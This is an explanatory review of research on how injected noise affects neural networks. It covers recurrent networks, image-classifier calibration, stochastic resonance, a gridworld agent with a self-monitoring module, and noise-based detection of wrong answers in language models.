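A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so its state at each time step depends on its state at the step before. Neuroscientists use such networks to model groups of brain cells. They often add noise during training, partly to imitate the variability of real neurons and partly to make the network more robust. In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) found that whether a network does at least as well without the noise, as is usually expected, depends on where the noise enters.

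Each unit in their networks passes the sum of its weighted inputs through a nonlinear activation function. In most experiments this was ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or a smooth version of it. Eckstein and Srinivasan added Gaussian noise either inside the activation function ("noise-in") or outside it ("noise-out"):

noise-in: new state = 0.8 × old state + 0.2 × f(weighted input + noise)

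noise-out: new state = 0.8 × old state + 0.2 × (f(weighted input) + noise)

In the main task, a network of 100 units received a number and had to output its sine after 100 time steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 during training. The researchers then tested the trained networks at many noise levels, including zero. The noise-in networks had the lowest error when the test noise roughly matched the training noise, and did worse with no noise or much more noise. The noise-out networks did best with no noise.

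Networks trained with noise also did best when tested with noise in several other tasks. One network steered a particle through a maze, another tracked its position from its speed and heading, and a third learned six tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering a direction and responding to it after a delay. For the last two, the best noise level was further below the training level. A network without recurrent connections also did best with noise, so the effect doesn't require them.

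In the sine task, networks trained with more noise had a stronger preference for noise, but their error was higher even at their best noise level, so the preference does not mean that the noise was beneficial overall. Networks trained with very little noise did best when tested with none. Eckstein and Srinivasan measured task error but not confidence.

The error has two parts. If a network runs many times on the same input with fresh noise, then

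mean squared error = (systematic error)² + variance

The systematic error is the distance between the average output and the correct one, and the variance measures how much the outputs scatter around their average. In the noise-in networks, the variance grew steadily with the noise, while the systematic error was large at zero noise, smallest near the training level and large again beyond it. Removing the noise did harm because it increased the systematic error. The best level in the recurrent networks was usually a little below the training level because less noise always means less variance.

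### How removing noise shifts the average

The systematic error comes from the bend in the activation function. For example, a ReLU unit whose weighted input is 0 outputs 0 without noise. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added before the activation function is applied, the sum is negative half of the time and the unit still outputs 0. The other half of the time the output is positive and averages 0.40, so the overall average is 0.20.

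If the noise is added after the function instead, its positive and negative values cancel and the average stays at 0. The shift also disappears far from the bend. With or without this noise, a unit with an average input of 2 has an average output of 2, and a unit with an average input of −2 has an average output of practically 0.

Suppose the correct output is 0 and training at a noise level of 0.5 has taught the next layer to subtract 0.20. The table shows the results at other noise levels. Total error is the square root of the mean squared error, and the last column is for the average of 100 such units with independent noise.

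| Test noise (SD) | Average output of a unit | Systematic error after subtracting 0.20 | Total error, one unit | Total error, average of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

With a single unit, the scatter outweighs the shift, and the best noise level is about 0.16. Averaging over 100 units removes most of the scatter but none of the shift, which is the same in every unit. This raises the best level to 0.49, just below the training level.

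Eckstein and Srinivasan checked this explanation in their trained networks. For each input, they found the states in which a network settled with and without the training noise, and calculated how the difference between those states would change the output. The predicted changes roughly matched the errors the network made when it ran without noise.

Training probably puts units near the bend because ReLU blocks part of the noise there. When noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added before the ReLU, a unit with an average input of 2 passes on all of it, while the output of a unit at the bend has a standard deviation of only 0.29. Training penalizes this variation, so it favours units near the bend, and the next layer can correct the shift in average output as long as the noise level stays the same. ReLU can't block noise added after it, so noise-out networks gain nothing from working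 near the bend.

To test this, the researchers trained single neurons to hold a fixed value while receiving both kinds of noise in different proportions. When the noise inside the function dominated, the neurons most accurately held values close to the bend, where neurons work best with some noise. When the noise outside the function dominated, they most accurately held values far from the bend. Neurons using the function tanh, which levels off near −1 and 1, showed a similar pattern close to those limits.

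In a recurrent network, noise added after the function can also shift the average, because it passes through the function at the next time step. Eckstein and Srinivasan built a neuron in which this happens, but the systematic error of their trained noise-out networks hardly changed with the noise level.

The same mechanism could affect both the calibration and the type-2 AUROC of a confidence signal, because removing noise lowers a unit's average output by different amounts for different inputs. Lowering every confidence value by the same amount would change only calibration. With noise of 0.5, a unit's average output is 0.10 when its average input is −0.25, and almost 0 when its average input is −1. Without noise, the output is exactly 0 in both cases. If a network's confidence depended on such a unit, removing the noise would turn a difference in confidence into a tie, and the AUROC could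 fall. This is a prediction from the mechanism, since these networks had no confidence output to test.

### A classifier with noise after the activation function

Experiments with a digit classifier support the noise-out result. In *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025) simulated the kinds of noise that occur in networks built from optical components. Their classifier had 20 hidden units with outputs between 0 and 1, and they added the noise after the activation function. They trained copies with different amounts of noise and tested each copy at many noise levels.

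A copy trained with very strong noise, with a standard deviation of 1, reached only about 35% accuracy during training. Its accuracy rose to about 60% with less noise at test, so running with the strong noise had lowered it by about 25 percentage points. Training with that noise also did lasting damage, because 60% was still about 30 points below the roughly 90% reached by the network trained without noise. A copy trained with a standard deviation of 0.45 showed no such damage. It reached close to 90% without noise and tolerated noise better than the others.

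In another version, every hidden unit received the same random value. Copies trained with this shared noise became almost immune to it, even at levels above those used in training. This may be because training makes the sum of incoming weights equal for all ten digits. A shared value c adds c times that sum to each digit's logit, so every logit would move by the same amount and softmax would give the same probabilities. Confidence would then be as well protected as accuracy, but Kolesnikov and Semenova measured only accuracy in this network. Training with noise doesn't guarantee such protection, since a small gridworld agent, covered in the next section, stayed fragile after it.

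### Noise during decisions under uncertainty

The networks described so far were tested on the task they were trained on. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making in artificial neural networks*, Findling and Wyart (2024) changed the task as well as the noise. They used rewards to train 50 recurrent networks of 48 units each, adding Gaussian noise to every unit before a tanh activation function. They call this computation noise, as opposed to noise in the input. They then fixed the weights and tested the networks on a harder version of the task.

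In the first task, eight symbols predicted which of two actions would bring a reward, with reliabilities from 60% to 90%. During training, each trial showed one symbol five times. During testing, each trial showed a sequence of different symbols, and the best strategy was to combine their evidence. For example, two symbols that each favour action 1 with 70% reliability slightly outweigh one that favours action 2 with 80% reliability, because the odds multiply to (7/3) × (7/3) × (1/4) = 1.36, a 58% chance that action 1 is right.

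Networks trained without noise based their choice on the first symbol alone. Those trained and tested with computation noise used all the symbols and gave more weight to the reliable ones. They chose the rewarded action 87.3% of the time, compared with 91.9% for an ideal observer. Networks trained with dropout reached 84.7%.

Findling and Wyart then turned off the computation noise after training, to separate its effect on learning from its effect on the trained network. Accuracy on the new task dropped sharply. In networks trained with dropout or input noise, turning the noise off improved accuracy. Dropout and input noise had therefore helped only through their effect on the weights during training, while computation noise was still necessary after training to maintain accuracy.

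A second task provides evidence that this drop did not come from a mismatch with training, which was the cause in Eckstein and Srinivasan's noise-in networks. The networks chose repeatedly between two options, one rewarded 95% of the time and the other 5%. The better option stayed the same throughout each game in training, but the two options swapped halfway through in testing. Networks trained without noise mostly kept to their first choice, while those trained with computation noise soon switched. Turning the noise off after training made the latter switch more slowly. But when the researchers both trained and tested networks on games with swaps, turning the noise off improved performance. The noise therefore helped only in a situation that training had not covered, probably by moving the network out of a stable state that would otherwise have kept it on its first choice.

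On a familiar task, removing noise helped these networks but harmed the noise-in networks described earlier, although the noise entered before the activation function in both. The activation function may be part of the reason. Tanh is symmetrical around zero, so a unit with an average input of 0 keeps the same average output when the noise is removed. The task may also matter, because small shifts in the output affect a choice between two actions less than they affect a sine output, where every deviation counts as an error. A direct comparison would have to vary the function and the task separately.

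In networks trained with computation noise, the random variation in the decision was larger when an outcome led to a larger update of the network's state. Findling and Wyart did not find this pattern in networks that received noise only after training, so training had determined how noise in individual units affected the decision.

Findling and Wyart did not measure confidence, but two of their observations are relevant to it. The main pattern of activity in the noisy networks followed the running balance of evidence for the two actions, which a confidence signal would need. In addition, the average size of the difference between the outputs for the two actions was only 6% smaller for the least reliable symbols than for the most reliable ones, but the standard deviation of that difference across trials was about 3.6 times as large. Information about reliability was therefore mostly in the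 variation between trials, which can't be measured from a single run. It is unknown whether either quantity differed between right and wrong answers, so neither can yet be called an error signal.

### Calibration after training with noise

In *Impact of Noise on Calibration and Generalisation of Neural Networks*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) measured the confidence of image classifiers. They trained the classifiers with many kinds of noise and turned all of it off for testing. Gal and Ghahramani, by contrast, leave dropout on during testing and interpret it as approximate Bayesian inference. The test images were either clean or had one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog or blur. The table shows results for small photographs in 100 categories, averaged over three training runs.

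| Noise during training | Wrong answers, clean | Wrong answers, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 59.5% | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| Gaussian, in inputs | 37.9% | 59.5% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian, in activations | 34.9% | 58.1% | 11.6% | 23.3% |
| Uniform, in activations | 34.6% | 57.8% | 9.9% | 20.6% |
| Dropout | 31.4% | 56.6% | 12.2% | 25.8% |

All three kinds of activation noise made the classifier more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. They improved calibration on the clean images but made it clearly worse on the corrupted ones, so a classifier can become more accurate on corrupted images while its confidence becomes less reliable. The Gaussian input noise had almost no effect, perhaps because it was weak.

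This pattern does not hold in general. With a different network and photographs of house numbers, dropout reduced the ECE from 15.5% to 6.5% on clean images and from 18.3% to 7.8% on corrupted ones. Ferianc and colleagues later ran a wider comparison that added text and tabular data, and they also found it difficult to transfer the benefits of noise from one domain to another. ECE measures only calibration, so these numbers don't show whether the noise changed how well confidence separated right from wrong answers.

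Cheon and Paik trained networks on random inputs and labels before training them on any real data. The networks had 2 to 6 layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer, and classified small photographs into ten categories. The random inputs were Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They drew new inputs and labels at every step, so there was nothing to memorize. They then trained the networks in the ordinary way on 500 to 32,000 real photographs.

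Accuracy can't rise above 10% in the noise phase, but confidence can still improve. A common training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the network gives one label a probability of 0.55 and the other nine 0.05 each, its average penalty on random labels is 2.76. If it gives every label 0.10, the average is 2.30, the lowest possible. Networks with random initial weights tend to favour some labels strongly for no reason, and the noise phase removes this tendency. Confidence then starts at the chance level and rises with accuracy once the real training begins.

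The main test used 1,000 photographs and ten networks per condition. Without the noise phase, average confidence on new photographs was significantly higher than accuracy. With it, the gap no longer differed significantly from zero (p = 0.13), though ten networks may be too few to detect a small gap. The noise phase lowered the ECE at every depth and amount of data, especially in deep networks with little data, where overconfidence is usually worst. It also raised accuracy, which could have reduced overconfidence by itself, but among networks with equal accuracy, those with the noise phase were still better calibrated.

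Cheon and Paik also showed the networks photographs of house numbers, which matched none of the ten categories. Networks with the noise phase were less confident about these images, and their confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. The researchers measured this separation with an AUROC, but didn't report the type-2 AUROC or add noise to the finished networks. In the press release *AI Learns to Say “I'm Not Sure”* (2026), KAIST, the researchers' university, says it expects the method to help initialize nearly all deep learning models. The experiments covered only small image classifiers.

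Noise can also improve calibration after ordinary training if the weights can change. *Slumbering to Precision* (2026) reports that a "sleep" phase after training lowered the ECE. In this phase, the network receives noise that resembles its training inputs while a simple learning rule adjusts the weights without labels.

### Stochastic resonance

In some systems, a moderate amount of noise improves performance even though training included none, an effect called stochastic resonance. A simple example is a detector that responds only when its input exceeds 1. A signal of 0.8 is too weak to trigger it alone. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added, the detector responds 34% of the time with the signal and 2% without it, so its responses carry information about the signal. Too little or too much noise makes the signal hard to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the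 rates are 2% and practically 0%, and with a standard deviation of 5 they are 48% and 42%.

Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, found a similar pattern with noise in the weights. They trained small networks to distinguish two kinds of images, such as the digits 7 and 9, and then binarized the weights, replacing each positive weight with 1 and each negative weight with −1. Accuracy at telling 7 from 9 fell to near chance, while accuracy on the easier task of telling 0 from 7 fell much less. They also tried adding random values, drawn uniformly from −a to a, to the trained weights before binarizing them. Very small values of a made no difference, moderate values raised accuracy, and large values reduced it to chance.

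Binarization makes a tiny weight as influential as a large one, and noise can partly undo this. If a is 0.1, a weight of 0.02 becomes 1 60% of the time and −1 40% of the time, which averages 0.2. A weight of 0.3 always becomes 1. On average, the small weight now has less influence than the large one, as it did before binarization. The noise must be modest, because very strong noise randomizes the signs of the large weights too.

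Jankowski and colleagues also raised accuracy without random noise, by flipping the signs of some of the smallest weights or by removing the smallest weights, so randomness was not essential. The noise had helped by repairing damage from binarization, and they reported no such gain for the original networks. They measured only accuracy, so the effect on confidence is unknown.

Eckstein and Srinivasan argue that the main difference between stochastic resonance and their finding is that their noise-in networks needed noise because training had fitted them to it. The best noise level in testing rose with the level used in training. Stochastic resonance, by contrast, occurs in systems that another change, such as a lower detector threshold, could also improve. The networks with binarized weights had learned without injected noise, so a match with training can't explain why moderate noise helped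 them.

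## A gridworld agent with a self-monitoring module

Few of the networks trained with noise had a confidence output, and none had a separate part that monitored the network's answers. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, December 2025) describes small agents with such a part, called the self-model. In one experiment, Phua removed the self-model from trained agents and measured accuracy and confidence. In another, Phua added noise to the agents' memory but measured only accuracy, so this experiment did not test how noise affects a confidence signal.

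### How the agent works

The agents move around MiniGrid, a simulated world of square cells. Each agent sees a patch of 7 by 7 cells and chooses one of seven actions at each step, such as moving forward or turning left. Phua modeled the agents on theories of human consciousness. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that many other brain processes can access. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the person also represents themselves as being in it.

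The shared store, or workspace, has four slots of 16 numbers each. A separate recurrent state of 64 numbers carries information from one time step to the next. The self-model has 89 inputs, made up of the recurrent state, a 16-number summary of the workspace, the agent's scores for the seven actions and two measures of uncertainty. It gets no direct input from the gridworld. The self-model outputs 64 numbers, which after training varied along only about two independent directions. The confidence output depends only on these 64 numbers. In the first experiment, the part of the agent that chooses actions reads the workspace directly, bypassing the self-model.

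In that experiment, the agent briefly saw one of two kinds of cue and went to one of two zones to report which kind it was. On some trials, noise made the cue harder to identify. On half of the trials, after the agent answered, a signal prompted it to report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A number above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won one point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong. Any other number counted as declining to bet and scored no points.

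If the chance of being right is p, a bet earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive whenever p is above 0.5. With two kinds of cue, even a guess is right half the time, so a sensible agent would bet on almost every trial. The intact agents declined only about 4% of the time. Winnings are therefore a poor measure of confidence here, and the type-2 AUROC is a better one because it uses the whole range of confidence values.

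Training didn't use the points either. The agents learned by imitating a hand-written program that knew the correct actions, during 4,000 episodes of up to 32 steps. The confidence output had its own supervised training, with a target of 1 if the agent's intended answer was correct and 0 if wrong. This training used the usual logarithmic penalty, so if the agent is right in 80% of the situations that look the same to it, a confidence of 0.8 gives the lowest average penalty. Webb and colleagues trained the confidence output of their image classifiers in the same way.

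Phua trained 20 copies of each agent from different random starting points, or seeds, and treated each copy as one data point. The analysis excluded copies that matched fewer than 95% of the program's actions. The program was absent during testing.

### Removing the self-model

Phua tested the trained agents twice, once intact and once with zeros in place of the self-model's 64 numbers. The table shows averages over the 20 copies.

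| | Self-model on | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | higher when accuracy was higher | about 0.54 on every trial |

Replacing the self-model's numbers with random noise or shuffled values also brought the AUROC to about 0.50. The confidence output therefore needed the right content from the self-model, not just any active input. Phua concludes that metacognition in these agents depends on the self-model, as higher-order theories would predict.

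But the lesion result follows from the wiring, whatever the agent has learned. A trained confidence output is a fixed function of its inputs. If all 64 inputs are zero on every trial, the confidence never changes, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, as Phua found in all 20 copies. Random or shuffled inputs make the confidence vary, but the variation is unrelated to the current answer, so the AUROC is about 0.5. Accuracy couldn't fall, because the actions did not depend on the self-model. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is presumably chance variation between test runs.

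The experiment is still a useful check that the agent works as designed, but it can't show that confidence requires a self-model. If a plain cable took the self-model's place, cutting it would remove the confidence signal too. A more informative design would let the confidence output also receive input from the workspace, so that it could still succeed without the self-model.

The AUROC of 0.92 is informative because training could have failed to produce a good confidence signal. The self-model also predicted correctness about 5 AUROC points better than principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most. The self-model had therefore learned to keep information about correctness in particular. In one copy, however, training failed and the AUROC was about 0.5. A linear probe on that agent's workspace predicted errors better than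 its self-model did, which suggests that the self-model had lost information that an outside observer could still extract.

Phua describes the lesion result as a double dissociation, but that term requires a second lesion with the opposite effect, one that harms accuracy and spares confidence. Phua's other lesion switched off the workspace while leaving the self-model on, and this too brought the AUROC to chance (0.49). It tested whether a self-model with nothing to monitor would become overconfident. It did not, and the agents declined more bets than before (about 14%). The low AUROC is again unsurprising, because an agent that can't access the cue has to guess, and no internal signal can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

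In this comparison, the intact agents had an average AUROC of 0.86 instead of 0.92. A few copies made no mistakes, so their AUROC was undefined, and Phua set it to 0.50, which lowered the average. Three such copies out of 20 would be enough to explain the difference, because (17 × 0.92 + 3 × 0.50)/20 = 0.86.

### The comparison with blindsight

Phua compares the agent without a self-model to people with blindsight. After damage to the primary visual cortex, these people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but their guesses about what is there are well above chance. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, review a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues with one such patient, GY. The researchers showed much weaker images in his normal field than in his blind field, so that his accuracy was similar in both.

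| | Normal field | Blind field |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 79% |
| Trials on which GY reported seeing the image | 43% | 3% |
| Trials on which GY bet on his answer | 66% | 69% |
| Correlation between betting and being right | 0.52 | 0.30 |

GY's bets were less informative in the blind field but far from useless, whereas the agent's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. The agent therefore imitates a more extreme form of blindsight than GY had. Thorat and Chopra also note that the evidence linking awareness to better judgments of one's own accuracy comes mainly from this one matched comparison.

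Bets depend on more than awareness. In an earlier experiment, GY made high bets after 48% of his correct answers in the blind field, and the researchers took this as a sign that he was unaware of the images. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* points out that changing the size of the bet could raise or lower this percentage, because people differ in how much they dislike losing. The AUROC avoids part of this problem because it depends only on the order of the confidence values.

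Webb and colleagues produced a similar pattern in a network without a self-model. They multiplied the activations in the first layer of a trained image classifier by 0.01 to imitate the faint signals that survive damage to the visual cortex. The classifier's d' stayed high, but its meta-d' fell to about zero. The confidence pathway was intact, and the decision and the confidence both used the network's last shared layer. Losing the confidence signal while keeping most of the accuracy is therefore not evidence of damage to a dedicated monitoring module.

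The shape of the confidence signal may explain this result. In the intact network, one direction in the last shared layer carried the evidence for one answer over the other, and a second carried roughly the absolute value of that evidence, which is the quantity needed to compute confidence. Plotted against the evidence, the first is a straight line and the second is a V. Each unit's response is a straight line on either side of a bend at zero. Very weak signals rarely push a unit across its bend, so the whole network's response is almost a straight line. The network can still tell the two answers apart, but it can no longer produce the V-shaped signal needed for confidence.

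The same researchers also added random noise to trained networks. Noise in the first layer lowered d' and raised confidence, as magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex had done in people. Noise in the last shared layer reduced meta-d' more than d', but weakening that layer's activations did not affect confidence selectively. The effect on the confidence signal depended on the layer and the kind of disturbance, even though the networks had no separate self-model.

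### Fewer slots in the workspace

Phua's second experiment varied the number of slots in the workspace. The agent saw two cues, crossed an empty room, and then reported one cue early and the other late. The cues reached the agent only through the workspace. With all four slots, agents without a self-model got both reports right in 99.5% of episodes. This fell to 28.1% with two slots and 0% with none. The two simpler agents, which had no workspace, performed at about chance.

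The agents without a workspace again failed because their wiring never gave them the cues. The drop from four slots to two is more informative. Distracting items overwrote the cue sooner when there were fewer slots. The cue's trace in the workspace lasted through four distractors with four slots, but was gone by the second distractor with two.

In five of the copies, Phua also trained a decoder to recover the stimulus from the agent's internal activations during the delay. The decoder succeeded almost perfectly at every workspace size above zero, including a single slot. Information about the stimulus could therefore remain in the network under conditions where the agent often failed the task. The comparison is loose because the decoder had to identify only one of two stimuli, while the agent had to report two cues at the right times.

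### Noise in the workspace

The third experiment reused the two-cue task. Phua added Gaussian noise to the workspace slots after the agent wrote to them and before it read them. Activations in these slots normally have a standard deviation of 1. Phua increased the noise step by step and recorded the level at which report accuracy fell to 75%.

| Agent | Noise level at which accuracy fell to 75% |
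|---|---|
| Workspace only | about 0.04 |
| Workspace only, trained with dropout and a penalty on large weights | 0.033 |
| Workspace only, trained with noise in the workspace | 0.035 |
| Workspace and self-model | above 0.50, the strongest noise tested |
| Workspace and self-model, with the self-model off during testing | above 0.50 |

The workspace-only agent's accuracy fell from 100% to near chance at a noise level of 0.10, while the self-model agent's was still above 80% at 0.50. These figures measure first-order performance. Plotting type-2 AUROC against noise would have shown whether the confidence signal failed at a lower or higher noise level than the answers did, and would have required only the confidence values from the same runs.

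Training with noise did not help the workspace-only agent, whereas some of Eckstein and Srinivasan's recurrent networks did best near the noise level they were trained with. Phua attributes the agent's fragility to the workspace broadcasting noise along with information. The agent chooses its actions directly from the slots, so no intermediate step can filter out the noise. But reading the slots directly would only pass the noise on, and noise of 0.04 is small compared with the slots' typical variation of about 1, so the actions must have depended on even smaller differences. In a simplified case with two options, accuracy is 75% when the evidence lies 0.67 standard deviations of the noise from the decision boundary, which here is 0.67 × 0.04 = 0.027. An agent that had learned to keep its possible answers further apart could broadcast the same noise and make far fewer mistakes.

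Other workspaces are much less fragile. In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) combined an image, a text and a list of attributes that all describe the same shape. Their workspace adds the three inputs with weights that sum to 1. Using clean data, they trained the workspace and the classifiers that use its output, then froze both. They then added noise to two of the three inputs and trained a small selector, with 4,544 parameters, to set the weights.

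Suppose two of three inputs have noise with a standard deviation of 5, which reaches the workspace unchanged. With equal weights, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √2 × 5/3 ≈ 2.4. If the selector gives the clean input a weight of 0.98 and each noisy input 0.01, the standard deviation is √2 × 5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.07. The trained selector learned to give noisier inputs less weight. It also recognized a clean input of a type that had always been noisy during its training, with accuracy falling by less than 5 percentage points, while accuracy with random weights collapsed.

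These results show that a shared workspace can be robust, but they don't directly contradict Phua's. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues added noise before the workspace and always left at least one input clean, so the selector could choose a clean input. Phua added the noise after the information was in the slots, when selecting among the inputs would no longer help.

### Why the self-model does not explain the robustness

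The last row of the table is the main reason for doubt. In that test, the self-model was off and the actions came directly from the workspace, yet the agent still tolerated strong noise, so the self-model can't have been filtering it. Phua draws the same conclusion and attributes the robustness more broadly to the agents' training or architecture, although other passages of the paper still describe the self-model as quality control for the workspace.

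Training is a plausible source, since learning to predict its own mistakes may have changed an agent's workspace in ways that remained when the self-model was off. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) found a lasting change of this kind in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*. They trained classifiers for digits, photographs and film reviews to predict their own hidden activations as a second task, which made the networks simpler on two measures, including the spread of the weights in the final layer. The researchers removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring, so the change was in the rest of the network.

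Smaller weights pass on less noise, but this probably does not fully explain the robustness of Phua's agents, because a penalty on large weights did not help the workspace-only agent. Phua's self-model also learned to support predictions of correctness, whereas the networks of Premakumar and colleagues learned to predict activations and were not tested for noise tolerance. An obvious missing control is a workspace-only agent that receives the same training on correctness through a simple output attached to the workspace. If it became equally robust, the extra training would be the cause.

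In pilot experiments with five copies per condition, Phua tested whether any bottleneck between the workspace and the actions would help. One agent passed the workspace through a small network with 64 outputs. It was right 88% of the time without noise, but 75% of the time at a noise level of only 0.023. Two simpler bottlenecks, one linear and one random, performed too poorly without noise to be informative. These controls count against the idea that an added layer is enough. They are weaker evidence about compression, because the workspace holds 4 × 16 = 64 numbers, so a layer with 64 outputs doesn't force the network to discard anything. The trained self-model, by contrast, used only about two dimensions.

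Another pilot agent had a self-model but no workspace, and received the noise in its recurrent state. Its accuracy fell to 75% at an average noise level of 0.063. Phua counts this as a modest improvement in tolerance, but the agent had little room to fall before reaching the threshold because its accuracy was only 80% without noise. That accuracy also varied a lot between copies. The result also shows that an agent can be fragile without a workspace to broadcast the noise.

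The full self-model agent looked less robust in the pilot than in the main experiment. Three of its five copies stayed above 75% accuracy at the strongest noise, but the other two fell to that level at a noise of about 0.17, which is still four times what the workspace-only agent tolerated. The agent's robustness evidently varies between training runs, and an average over 20 copies can hide this variation.

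Tolerance to noise was also different from coping with unfamiliar conditions. Phua compared several measures with how much accuracy agents lost when test conditions differed from training. Agents that scored higher on an index of broadcasting tended to lose more accuracy (a correlation of 0.39). The broadcasting index and a complexity measure together explained 17% of the variation in this loss, and adding type-2 AUROC raised that to 37%. However, the AUROC was about 0.50 in every agent without a self-model, so it mostly reflected which agents had one. As Phua acknowledges, the increase is not independent evidence that good confidence signals predict how an agent will cope with new conditions.

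### A complexity measure that gave the opposite result

Phua also borrowed the perturbational complexity index from research on human consciousness. To compute it, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the response at many places over time. According to *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, a statistical test turns the response into a grid of ones and zeros that marks significant activity. A compression algorithm then measures how much the grid can shrink, with a correction for the proportion of ones. A repetitive pattern compresses well and gets a low score.

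Supporters often motivate the index with integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how strongly a system's parts work together. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* describes 0 as complete integration and 1 as complete segregation or randomness. Healthy waking brains have values in between, and researchers generally take values below 0.31 as a sign of unconsciousness.

In Phua's version, the perturbation is a pulse of noise, and the score is the complexity of the activity that follows. The workspace agent had the lowest score, 0.33, compared with 0.84 for the simplest agent and 0.78 for a recurrent agent without a workspace. This is the opposite of what would be expected if more integrated agents gave more complex responses. One explanation Phua offers is that a common store drives many units together, which makes their activity redundant and easy to compress. Another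 is that the simpler agents responded erratically, and erratic activity compresses poorly, so it scores as complex.

Both explanations are consistent with the human index, which doesn't always rise with integration and is highest for pure randomness. The agents' scores can't be compared with the human threshold of 0.31, because the recordings and calculations differ. The agents are also hard to compare with each other, because Phua describes the pulse as entering the workspace, which the two simpler agents don't have, so it must have entered them somewhere else. Phua treats the result as a warning about transferring the measure to artificial agents, not as evidence against using it in people.

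This result matters for noise experiments because it shows that complex activity after a disturbance can be a sign of failure. Phua therefore also calculated the complexity on correct trials minus the complexity on incorrect ones. This difference would be an error signal if it were reliably above or below zero, but it added only about 2 percentage points to the variation explained in the comparison of unfamiliar conditions.

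### Phua's own limits on the conclusions

With 20 copies per group, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Phua therefore puts most weight on the large, consistent effects, such as the collapse of the workspace-only agent, and treats the exact thresholds as exploratory. The gridworld tasks were short and simple, and noise might build up in a task with continuous movement. It is also unknown whether an agent could learn useful confidence from rewards alone, without being trained on which of its answers were correct.

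Phua states that the agents are not conscious and calls them reference implementations of theories. Phua describes the way they meet functional tests without feeling anything as an example of "pseudo-consciousness". *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) finds a related gap in global workspace theory. Very simple models can contain a working workspace, but the theory does not specify which conditions are necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

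## Language models perturbed to reveal wrong answers

Phua added noise to find out how much an agent could tolerate. Noise can also be used to test individual answers. If a small disturbance changes a language model's answer to a question, the answer may be less likely to be right. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Liu and colleagues used this idea to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but incorrect responses. They add random noise, while a later method pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction.

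### Ten noisy runs of one question

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Liu and colleagues add noise to the MLP activations. In their main case, the procedure was as follows:

1. Draw random values between 0 and 0.07.
2. Add them to the MLP activations in layers 20 to 32 while the model writes an answer.
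3. Draw new noise and repeat until there are ten answers.
4. Take the final answer from each response and calculate the entropy of the ten.
5. Treat the most common answer as the model's answer, and high entropy as a sign that it is wrong.

Entropy here depends only on the final answers, so ten differently worded solutions that all end in 18 have an entropy of zero. The entropy is 0.33 if one of the ten answers differs from the rest and 2.30 if all ten are different.

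The model was Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023 with 32 layers, and the questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without added noise, low entropy identified correct answers with an AUROC of 0.7156. Noise raised this to 0.7614. The accuracy of the majority answer rose only slightly, from 23.64% to 24.09%.

With GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and this accuracy, an AUROC in this range has a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points, so a gain of 4.6 points is probably not due to chance. But noise does not always help this much. With Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, it raised the AUROC on TriviaQA's trivia questions only from 0.8200 to 0.8202, which makes no practical difference.

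The two AUROCs are also computed on different sets of answers, because noise can change the majority answer. The 0.45-point rise in accuracy is a net gain of about six problems out of 1,319. Noise could, for example, have corrected 23 answers and made 17 others wrong, and those new errors might be especially easy to detect. A cleaner comparison would grade one fixed answer per question, such as the model's answer at temperature zero without noise, and use the noisy runs only to measure confidence in it.

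This problem can be larger with other disturbances. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, ran image classifiers on 50 altered versions of each photograph and measured how often the label stayed the same. With a ResNet-50 network and photographs in ten categories, Gaussian pixel noise gave an AUROC of 0.65 and elastic distortions gave 0.90. But the distortions also raised the error rate from 6.3% on the original images to 8.1%, so they caused at least a fifth of the errors they helped to detect.

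### The Bayesian interpretation

The method of Liu and colleagues descends from the proposal by Gal and Ghahramani to leave dropout on during testing. The reasoning is Bayesian. Many different settings of a network's weights would fit its training data about equally well, and ordinary training picks one of them. A Bayesian network would keep a probability distribution over all the settings, called the posterior, and average its predictions over that distribution:

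p(answer | question, data) = average of p(answer | question, weights) over weights drawn from the posterior

The posterior of a large network is too complicated to compute. Gal and Ghahramani argued that training with dropout fits a simple approximation to it, and that each run with dropout draws one network from this approximation. Liu and colleagues treat activation noise as a similar draw, since adding a value to an activation is equivalent to changing a bias.

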